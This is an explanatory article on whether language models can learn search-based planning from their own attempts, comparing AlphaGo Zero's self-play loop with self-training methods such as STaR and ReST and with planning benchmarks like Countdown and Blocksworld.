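# Can language models learn to plan by search through training on their own failures?

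## What search-based planning and self-training are

Search-based planning means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal by trying alternatives, judging where they lead and dropping those that fail. Self-training means training a model on its own attempts after a person or program has checked or scored them. AlphaGo, a Go program that DeepMind built in the 2010s, combined the two, and its successors played several board games better than any human. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also train on their own attempts, including failed ones. Researchers disagree about whether this gives them an ability to plan comparable to AlphaGo's, partly because they use words like "plan", "search" and "learning from failure" loosely.

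### States, actions and dead ends

Most of the vocabulary comes from automated planning, a branch of computer science much older than language models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) defines planning as finding a sequence of actions that turns an initial state into a goal state. A state is a complete description of the situation, an action changes one state into another, and the goal is a condition that the final state must meet. If a truck and a package are in Paris and the package should be in London, "load, drive to London, unload" is a plan. A verifier is a program, rule or person that determines whether an attempt succeeded.

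Researchers often study language models with the number game Countdown. The player gets a few numbers and a target, and has to reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. A verifier needs only arithmetic to check a solution, but finding one is harder. *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, a paper on planning benchmarks, shows that the general game is NP-complete, which means that no known method can quickly solve every large instance.

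Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 24. The state is the set of numbers still on the table, and an action replaces two of them with the result of one operation. A player who starts with 5 × 7 = 35 has 2, 3 and 35 left, which cannot be combined to make 24. That state is a dead end, a partial solution that no further actions can complete. The dead end isn't obvious, so the player may spend a while on it before giving up. Backtracking means returning to an earlier choice and taking another option. Here, the player returns to the four original numbers and tries 7 × 3 = 21, then 5 − 2 = 3, then 21 + 3 = 24.

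Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows four operations (counting subtraction and division in one direction only), so there are 24 possible first moves. There are then 12 possible moves with the three remaining numbers and 4 with the last two, which makes 1,152 sequences in all. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for the four-number game. Only nine of these sequences end at 24, so a player who moves at random succeeds once in 128 games. After 20 of the 24 first moves, the target can no longer be reached. A computer can run through 1,152 sequences in an instant, but the count rises to 46,080 for five numbers and 2,764,800 for six, and a language model that searches in writing has to write out every step. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) kept to four numbers partly because a written search over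 five could run to 60,000 tokens, the word-sized units in which these models read and write.

Search becomes more practical when a program can judge a state before playing it out. A value estimate is a guess at how likely a state is to end in success, which depends on who is playing. For the random player, the value is 1/128 at the start, 1/16 after 7 × 3 = 21, and zero after 5 × 7 = 35. Calculating these values exactly requires the search that the estimate is meant to avoid, so programs use approximations. Gandhi and colleagues used one that compares the sum of the remaining numbers with the target. It correctly ranks 7 × 3 (the remaining numbers add up to 28, which is 4 off) above 5 × 7 (40, which is 16 off). However, it ranks 2 × 7 = 14 above both, because 14, 3 and 5 add up to 22, which is only 2 off, and that move is a dead end. Because the estimate can be wrong, a searcher that uses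 it still needs to be able to go back.

### How a language model writes, and what training changes

Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, puts this in the language of reinforcement learning: the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next step a probability. (This "state" differs from the state of the puzzle, since a single Countdown move takes several tokens to write.)

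In ordinary generation, a language model can only add tokens. It cannot erase "5 × 7 = 35" after writing it, so it can backtrack only by writing more, for example that 35 does not lead to a solution and that the numbers are again 2, 3, 5 and 7. It does this in its chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before its final answer.

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, making each token in them more probable given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the texts itself, each text receives a reward, and training makes its tokens more or less probable according to that reward. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the kind that matters most here, the reward depends only on whether the final result passed a verifier.

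### What becomes of a failed attempt

The phrase "training on failures" covers very different practices. The simplest is rejection fine-tuning, which discards the failures. The model makes many attempts at each problem, a verifier picks out the successful ones, and the model learns to imitate them. Patel lists "No Learning from Mistakes" among the method's defects because errors that recur in the discarded attempts are not penalized.

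Outcome-based reinforcement learning does penalise it, by making failed attempts less likely. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, each scored 1 or 0, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its adjusted score is 7/8 and every token in it becomes more likely, while each failure gets −1/8 and every token in it becomes less likely. The penalty applies to good moves as well as bad ones, so if a failed attempt opened well with 7 × 3 = 21 and then went wrong with 21 × 5 = 105, both moves become less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every adjusted score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. For the random Countdown player, that would happen in 94% of groups. *InT* reports a similar difficulty with real models. On a set of Olympiad-level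 mathematics problems, more than 80% of groups contained no success when training began.

Even so, a crude penalty can work well. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family only on their failed attempts, with no reward for correct ones. The trained models did better than the starting models at every number of tries up to 256, and often matched full reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that making wrong answers less likely shifts probability to other answers the model was already fairly likely to give. If that is right, training on failures only teaches the model what to avoid, and the knowledge of what to do instead must already be in the model.

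A failed branch can also stay in the training text, followed by backtracking and a better attempt, so that the model learns to recover. Gandhi and colleagues support this, arguing that language models rarely see "fruitful mistakes" in training because most text records the outcome of thinking and leaves out the wrong turns. Qin and colleagues object that a model trained by imitation copies the mistake as well as the recovery, and may learn to make mistakes it could have avoided.

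Yang and colleagues prefer to replace the bad step. Their model receives its own failed attempt and a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a substitute for it. They then fine-tune the model on the correct steps before the error, followed by the substitute. They tested the substitutes on 334 problems the model had failed in all 128 tries. Continuing from the substitute instead of the original wrong step raised the success rate from 0.07% to 1.56% and the number of problems solved at least once from 29 to 80. The success rate is still low, and the method requires an existing solution to each problem. Without the reference solution, the rate fell to 0.17%.

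### Four things that look like planning

We can tell little from a correct plan about how it was produced. For example, any of four processes could have produced "7 × 3 = 21, 5 − 2 = 3, 21 + 3 = 24".

In tree search, a program outside the model explores branching continuations and tallies the results, while the model proposes moves and estimates values. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) call this external search in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. Because the program performs the search, researchers know that search is happening, and they can switch the program off to see how well the model does alone.

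In written-out search, the model carries out the search in its own text, including dead ends and backtracking. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example in which the task is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, which hits the target but leaves the 3 unused. After two dead ends from there, it backtracks and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to two more. It then backtracks again and finishes with 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. Writing out the search can change the answer. Schultz and colleagues show a chess position in which their model's immediate evaluation favours a move to d6, but the tree it writes out leads it to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

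But a model that writes text resembling search might have given the same answer without it. One check is to cut the text off before the first return to an earlier step and see whether the success rate drops. Qin and colleagues used another check, counting the wrong end points that a model visits before it finds a solution. Their model had learned from records of depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next. It tended to visit many wrong end points on the same puzzles as the algorithm did.

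Latent planning leaves no such trail, because it happens in the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for it. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must also shape the text leading up to it. Their simplest example is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must already represent "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a".

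Reading a future word out of a model's activations is not enough to show that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 has a perfectly readable future and no plan. The experimenter also has to alter the representation and check whether the output changes to match. Working with a variant of Countdown, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, could read from a very small model's activations whether the target was still within reach, but pushing the activations in the "within reach" direction did not consistently improve the model's solutions. A model can also meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions without ever comparing two options and rejecting one, so latent planning in their sense need not be latent search.

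The remaining possibility is a learned rule of thumb that needs no search. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks, you can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Corrêa and colleagues saw Google's Gemini models do this often. The resulting plans are valid but can be very long, and producing them doesn't require weighing alternatives. The signs of such a rule would be an absence of dead ends, effort that grows with the length of the plan rather than the number of options, and sudden failure when the rule stops working, for example on a table with room for only three blocks.

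Latent planning and a good rule of thumb are the hardest pair to tell apart. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) checked after each Countdown equation whether the target was still reachable. Most of their models trained to predict several tokens ahead kept it reachable more often than models trained to predict only the next token, and the researchers conclude that the multi-token models plan ahead. The measurement does show better early moves, but a rule of thumb that favours good openings would produce the same pattern. Excluding that explanation would require intervening on the activations or finding puzzles on which the rule misleads.

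### Three questions for the evidence

The easiest thing to establish is whether a model plans well, which we can do by giving it new problems and counting the answers that a verifier accepts. A high score doesn't show whether the model plans by search, so we need the observations above to determine that.

The third question, whether training on its own attempts taught the model, requires a comparison with the base model, which is the model before that training. Because a model can be able to solve a problem but rarely do so, researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. On the puzzle above, the random player has a pass@1 of under 1% and a pass@128 of 63%. Training that raised its pass@1 to 63% would make the player much more reliable, even if it could already have found every solution by chance before training.

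It also matters whose attempts the model learned from. Gandhi and colleagues trained their model first on searches by hand-written solvers, then on its own searches. The model's performance after the first stage is evidence that a language model can learn to search, but not that it can learn this from its own failures.

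## How AlphaGo learned from its own games, 2016 to 2019

DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) also began by imitating human players and then trained on its own games. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero (2017), AlphaZero (2017 and 2018) and MuZero (2019), skipped the imitation. People who compare language models with AlphaGo often mean AlphaGo Zero's training loop, which uses lost games very differently from the original AlphaGo's.

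In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program can't check every continuation as it can in four-number Countdown. It has to choose which moves to examine, and it has to estimate the value of positions it doesn't play to the end.

### AlphaGo: imitation, then wins and losses

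Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained AlphaGo in stages. They first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from games played on an online Go server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time.

A copy of this network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Each move received a score z, which was +1 if the player who made it went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The training program changed the network's weights in proportion to

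z × gradient of log p(a | s)

where p(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to move a in position s, and the gradient is the direction of change that makes this move more likely. A win therefore makes all of the winner's moves more likely, and a loss makes all of the loser's moves less likely, good ones included. This is the same crude penalty that outcome-based reinforcement learning applies to a language model's failed answers.

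After a day of this training, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Without any search, it won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The last stage trained a value network to estimate from a position who will win. When trained on every position of complete games, the network memorised the games, because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then had the reinforcement-trained policy play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions.

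The finished program combined tree search with the value network, quick simulated playouts and the imitation policy network. The reinforcement-trained policy played better on its own, but the imitation network guided the search better. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. So when AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the imitation network proposed the moves for the search to consider. The reinforcement-trained policy, which had learned from wins and losses, contributed only the games used to train the value network.

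### One turn of AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that started from random weights and had two outputs. For any position, it gives a list of move probabilities, p, and a value estimate, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts at the current position and goes down the tree of continuations, at each step taking the move with the highest value of

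Q(s, a) + k × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is a position and a is a move. N(s, a) is the number of times that earlier simulations took this move in this position, and N(s) is the total for all moves in the position. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search. The constant k sets the weight given to exploration. The term after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search revisits them.

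When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program stores the new priors there and passes the value back up the path, updating the averages and visit counts along the way. Every simulation starts again from the top of the tree, so dropping a bad line takes no extra work.

Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 100 simulations, the search has visited them 20, 70 and 10 times, with average values of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.30. If k is 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/21 = 0.386, B scores 0.392 and C scores 0.391, so the next simulation takes B. The prior favoured A, but the positions after A were worse than those after B. C's average value is close to B's, but it has only ten visits because its prior was low. The visit counts thus depend on both the network's first estimate and the results of the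 search. AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the priors at the top of the tree so that a low prior would not keep the search from trying a good move.

The shares of the visits, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, become the new training target for the policy. (A setting called temperature can sharpen these shares; the example uses them as they are.) The program also chooses its actual move from the visit counts, at random in proportion to them for the first 30 moves of a game and then always the most visited. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program stores every position with its visit shares and the final result. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

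l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

In this formula, z is the result for the player to move, +1 or −1, and v is the network's value estimate. The sum runs over the legal moves, where π(a) is a move's share of the visits and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. The constant c is small, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of the network's weights, θ. The c‖θ‖² term discourages large weights and so limits memorisation. The (z − v)² term pulls the value estimate towards the result, and the sum, or policy term, pulls the network's probabilities towards the visit shares. In the example, the policy term starts at 1.18 and reaches its minimum of 0.80 when the network's probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

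The improved network then guides the next searches, which start from better priors and values. If the visits had been 60, 30 and 10, the target would have equalled the prior and the policy would have learned nothing from the position. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) makes this point about searches that use little compute, which can fill a training set with positions whose targets mostly repeat the network's priors.

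After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

### What a lost game changes

Suppose the player in the example chose B and lost the game. The 2016 rule would make B less likely and A and C more likely. AlphaGo Zero would raise B's probability from 0.3 towards 0.7, as it would after a win, because the policy's target comes from the search, not the game's result.

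The loss affects the value estimate instead. If the network had put the position at +0.5, the squared error is 2.25 after a defeat and 0.25 after a victory, so the defeat pulls the estimate down hard. Later searches that pass through similar positions then find lower values there. If B really was the mistake, those searches will visit it less, and the policy will follow. (Both outputs share one network, so correcting the value also shifts weights that the policy uses, but it doesn't change the policy's target.)

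AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero learned from their errors in different ways. AlphaGo's policy learned to avoid the moves it had played in lost games. AlphaGo Zero's policy learned to imitate a search, and lost games helped that search evaluate positions more accurately. The policy still learned to play a good move from a lost game if the search had favoured it.

In *Eric Jang*, an interview with a researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, the podcaster Dwarkesh draws the same contrast with language models. He writes that ordinary reinforcement learning has to work out which of perhaps 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, while AlphaGo's search suggests "a strictly better action every single move". This slightly overstates how reliable the search is. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that search improves the policy only while the value estimates are accurate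 enough, and that the data for those estimates are scarce. A 200-move game yields 200 policy targets but only one result, and this shortage of results had made the 2016 value network memorise its games.

The best direct comparison of the two kinds of training comes from outside DeepMind. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration. The "expert" is a slow, strong tree search. The "apprentice" is a network that learns to imitate the expert and then guides the next search, making it stronger. They tested the method on Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

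Anthony and colleagues first trained their apprentice to imitate a plain search with 10,000 simulations per move, and it matched that search, winning 87 of 162 games. When the apprentice then guided the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Starting from the same network, expert iteration reached stronger policies faster than the reinforcement learning method of the 2016 AlphaGo, and it varied little between runs. The experiments covered only one game, on a small 9 × 9 board, but they are good evidence that imitating a search can teach a policy more than wins and losses alone.

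Imitating the search's whole distribution of visits across moves also helped. A network trained on each move's share of the visits predicted the search's chosen move no better than one trained only on the chosen moves, but it was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. When two moves are nearly equal, training on visit shares penalises the network less for confusing them.

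### What made the loop work

The loop does not depend on anything peculiar to Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero, counting a draw as z = 0. The final results followed in 2018, when Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reported 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero also won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. All these games share four features that the loop relied on:

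- an exact simulator;
- a certain verdict;
- a limited set of moves;
- an opponent that grows stronger with the learner.

Because AlphaGo knew the rules, it could try any move, see which position followed, and take the move back. A reader commenting on *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post about AlphaGo and language models, argues that this ability is why AlphaGo improved. The tree of possible games contains everything in Go, so computing more of it is in effect collecting new data. A language model that retrains on its own longer deliberations gains no such information about the outside world, though it may learn to reach the best answers it can already produce sooner.

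*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model, so the simulator did not have to be given in advance. One part of the network turns the board or screen into an internal state. Another predicts the next state and any immediate reward from that state and an imagined move. A third gives the policy and value for each state. For the current position and several moves ahead, training compares these predictions with the search results and rewards that MuZero obtained.

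In Go, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero. Its learned model also worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those in training. But MuZero played its games in the real environment, which supplied the true results, so it could correct errors in its model by playing more.

A program could calculate the result of each game with certainty, so a player could not raise its score by persuading a judge that it had won. Human Go players normally stop early and agree on who owns which territory, so automatic scoring required explicit rules. AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which assign a definite score to any final position, and every game ended after at most 722 moves.

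The set of moves was fixed and fairly small. The policy had 362 outputs in Go (one for each point on the board and one for passing), 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi, and the program removed the illegal ones. With 1,600 simulations per move in Go, the search could return to promising moves many times, so each move's share of the visits was informative.

Self-play also kept opponents at a suitable level of difficulty. Every game of Go has a winner, so even two random players produce as many successes as failures. A language model training on a fixed set of problems, however, can fail every attempt in a group. As a Go network improves, its opponent improves with it and the games stay close. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best previous one. AlphaZero dropped this test and used the latest network.

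The opponent may be the easiest of the four to replace. MuZero set records for average score across 57 Atari games, most of which it played without an opponent that learned. But Atari games award points during play, so a weak player gets feedback long before the game ends. A model solving a mathematics problem scored only on its final answer has neither an evenly matched opponent nor points along the way.

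### How much search a network can absorb

Without search, the network became very strong but still played much worse than it did with search, even though its policy was trained to imitate the search. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, one machine (2016) | 1,517 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days (2017) | 3,055 | 5,185 |

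Using a single network evaluation per move and no search, AlphaGo Zero came within 90 rating points of the full AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 and searched with 176 graphics processors. Imitating search accounts for only part of this strength, because the network's design had also improved. In tests with search, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 points, and that combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. The 1,517 rating is also for the imitation policy. Judging by its win rate, the reinforcement-trained policy would rate at least 240 points higher.

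After 40 days of training to imitate the search, the network alone was rated 3,055, still 2,130 Elo points below the full program. Taken literally, the Elo formula predicts that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program, though nobody can measure a gap that large directly. The network alone is the fair comparison for a language model that answers without a search program around it.

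A network can keep learning from search even while play with search remains stronger, because each improvement to the network also strengthens the next search. In Hex, later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts that used it.

Part of the gap between play with and without search may come from the training method. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), AlphaZero with search quickly reached the best possible result in a game that ends in a draw under perfect play, but it did considerably worse when the search was removed. A modified version called VISA-VIS also played perfectly with search but learned a significantly stronger policy. AlphaZero's training target had stopped changing by then, so its policy had learned less than it could have. The search made up for the policy's errors by averaging over many simulations, and training did little to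 correct them.

The size of the gap also depends on the game. In Atari, MuZero played well with a single simulation, which means taking the policy's move directly. More search helped only slightly, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search", and that errors in the learned model may have limited the benefit of further search. Researchers later examined the activations of chess networks to study whether such networks search internally, which the Atari result does not establish.

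## First self-training loops and the case that language models cannot plan, 2022 to 2023

The first self-training loops for language models, in 2022 and 2023, used only part of AlphaGo Zero's method. A model made attempts, a program checked them, and the model trained on the ones that passed, but no tree search improved the attempts first. In the same years, other researchers tested language models on simple planning puzzles and concluded that the models could not plan. People still use the arguments from this period, although all the experiments used models that are now several generations old, and Corrêa and colleagues have since found frontier models competitive with the best planning programs.

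### STaR and its second pass

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on its own written reasoning. They needed a large set of questions with known answers, but only about ten examples of worked reasoning. One round of the method, whose name is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", goes like this:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a question, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. It gets one attempt per question.
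2. A program compares the answer with the known one and keeps the reasoning only if they match.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer as a hint, and the model writes a justification for it. The program keeps the justification if it ends in the right answer.
4. The program removes the hint, so the text looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything the program kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

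The hint makes reasoning easier because the model can work backwards from it. In one of the examples that show the model how to do this, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint is "grocery cart". The justification is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and a cart fits best.

STaR uses a wrong answer only to mark the question as one that needs a hint in this second pass. It doesn't return the wrong reasoning to the model or include it in the training text.

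Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR without hints approximates a reinforcement learning update:

[1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong] × gradient of log p(reasoning, answer | question)

The 2016 AlphaGo trained its policy with the same rule, except that it counted a loss as −1, which made the losing moves less likely, while here a failure counts as 0 and has no effect on training.

They tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

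| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J trained to answer without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Share of training questions used, with hints | 86.7% | 28.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. Its GSM8K result was weaker. Hints added only 0.5% of the training questions, and 71% still contributed nothing to the final model.

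Hints helped more with addition. GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with hints, and after 16 rounds the model solved 89.5% of sums with up to five digits. Without hints, it generally had to become good at sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

Checking only the final answer also lets bad reasoning through. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a random guess is right 20% of the time, and the program keeps whatever reasoning came before a correct guess. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more varied attempts instead of using hints, but this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the trained models got worse. The loop also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. It could not get started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition.

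### ReST and larger models

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023), Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues sampled many outputs from a model and trained it on those that scored above a threshold. They repeated the training with a higher threshold before sampling again. According to *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024), the method significantly improved machine translation on automatic metrics and in human ratings.

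In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified ReST for problems whose answers are either right or wrong and applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models. They used MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and APPS, a set of programming problems. In each round, the model made 32 attempts at every MATH problem or 64 at every APPS problem. A program checked the answers or ran the code, and the training set took at most ten correct solutions per problem. So at least 22 of the 32 attempts at each MATH problem and 54 of the 64 at each APPS problem went unused, including all the failures and the surplus correct solutions to easy problems.

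Accuracy on new problems rose by about 6 percentage points on both sets, and the larger model gained slightly more than the smaller one. Training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, even with one solution per question in both cases. The researchers suggest this may be because a model's own solutions resemble what it already writes.

Singh and colleagues left out STaR's second pass because, in early tests, hints led to many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning. Their method is therefore rejection fine-tuning, repeated over several rounds. The model found no correct solution for about a third of the 7,500 MATH training problems, so it could not learn from them.

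STaR and ReST showed that a language model can improve by training on its own successful outputs. But the tasks were translation, arithmetic, mathematics, programming and everyday questions, and none of the experiments tested whether the models compared alternatives or backtracked from dead ends.

### Blocksworld under other names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested planning directly, with puzzles from a competition for planning programs. The main puzzle was Blocksworld, which involves restacking blocks. The prompt gives the rules in English, one solved example and a new problem. A program then translates the model's plan into a formal language and checks whether every step is legal and the last step reaches the goal.

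In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested language models on 600 Blocksworld problems with only three to five blocks each. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 206 (34.3%), and an earlier model, Instruct-GPT3, solved 41. Of 50 people given one problem each, 39 (78%) found a valid plan. GPT-4 did worse in Logistics, a puzzle about moving packages by truck and plane, solving 28 of 200 problems.

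They then disguised Blocksworld by changing its vocabulary. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and an empty hand became "harmony". Another version replaced the names with random strings of letters and digits. The prompt still gave the rules, so the puzzle was the same for a planning program.

| GPT-4, problems solved out of 600 | Normal names | Misleading names | Random strings |
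|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Rules and one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |

Changing the names would not have affected a system that searched through the stated rules, so this is strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on what it had read about blocks, hands and stacks. It is weaker evidence about language models in general. With the prompts in the table, GPT-4 had to give the plan immediately and had no room to write out a search. When the example also showed the state before and after each action, GPT-4 solved 54 of the problems with misleading names instead of 26. The researchers also had no human score for the disguised puzzle, which people might find much harder too.

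Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with solutions. This raised the number of test problems it solved from 6 to 122 out of 600. The improvement was large, but the model still failed most of the problems, and the researchers describe the effect as limited. Because they supplied the solutions, the experiment doesn't show what a model could learn from its own attempts.

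### Recall and outside verifiers

Subbarao Kambhampati, who led this research at Arizona State University, concluded that language models recall plans instead of making them. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) calls this "approximate retrieval", in which the model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text. He distinguishes knowing what usually goes into a plan from fitting the steps together so that none spoils another. A model with only the first ability can write a plausible wedding plan, because nobody executes the text literally, but Blocksworld requires the second.

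In his view, fine-tuning on solved problems doesn't change this, because it only turns planning into a memory task. But AlphaGo Zero's training did much the same, and its network could then play strong moves without searching, even in new positions. If that counts as retrieval, then retrieval can produce very good plans, and a high score can't refute Kambhampati's claim. His objection is better understood as being about how models plan than how well they plan.

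Kambhampati proposed using the model to suggest plans and a separate program to verify them. Valmeekam and colleagues tried this on problems that GPT-4 had failed. The verifier reported the errors in each plan, and GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times. It solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems and 35 of 50 Logistics problems, but only 5 of 50 Blocksworld problems with misleading names. Some of the improvement may have come from more tries. Still, GPT-4's failed plans were often partly right. A conventional program that repairs faulty plans needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's Blocksworld plans, compared with 15.8 when it started without a plan.

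Letting the model check its own plans worked much less well. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 produced worse plans when a language model checked them than when a reliable program did. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result for graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 did worse with self-criticism than without it, because it sometimes failed to recognise a correct colouring and went on to a wrong one. Its criticisms were also often wrong on the 24 puzzle, the version of Countdown in which the target is 24.

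People who expected self-criticism to work often reasoned that checking a solution is easier than finding one. This is true for a computer program solving Countdown, but Kambhampati replies that it needn't be true for a language model. If the model recalls plausible criticisms the same way it recalls plausible plans, the difficulty of the underlying problem doesn't matter.

Kambhampati and colleagues infer that a model can't improve by writing plans, criticising them itself and training on the results. This doesn't rule out improvement through STaR or ReST on problems with known answers, because those answers come from outside the model. They expect plans that have passed an outside verifier to make better training data. They also allow that a model might learn to criticise usefully if its training included corrections as well as correct answers.

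### LeCun's compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected to the way language models write. They are autoregressive, which means that they produce each token from the ones before it. His posts on the subject, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, define e as the probability that any given token leaves the tree of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

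(1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, an answer is correct 37% of the time at 100 tokens, 0.7% at 500 tokens, and 0.004% at 1,000 tokens. Better training can reduce e, but even if e is 0.1%, the chance of a correct answer falls to 37% at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000. LeCun concluded that the problem would remain as long as models were autoregressive.

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct but assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it went along.

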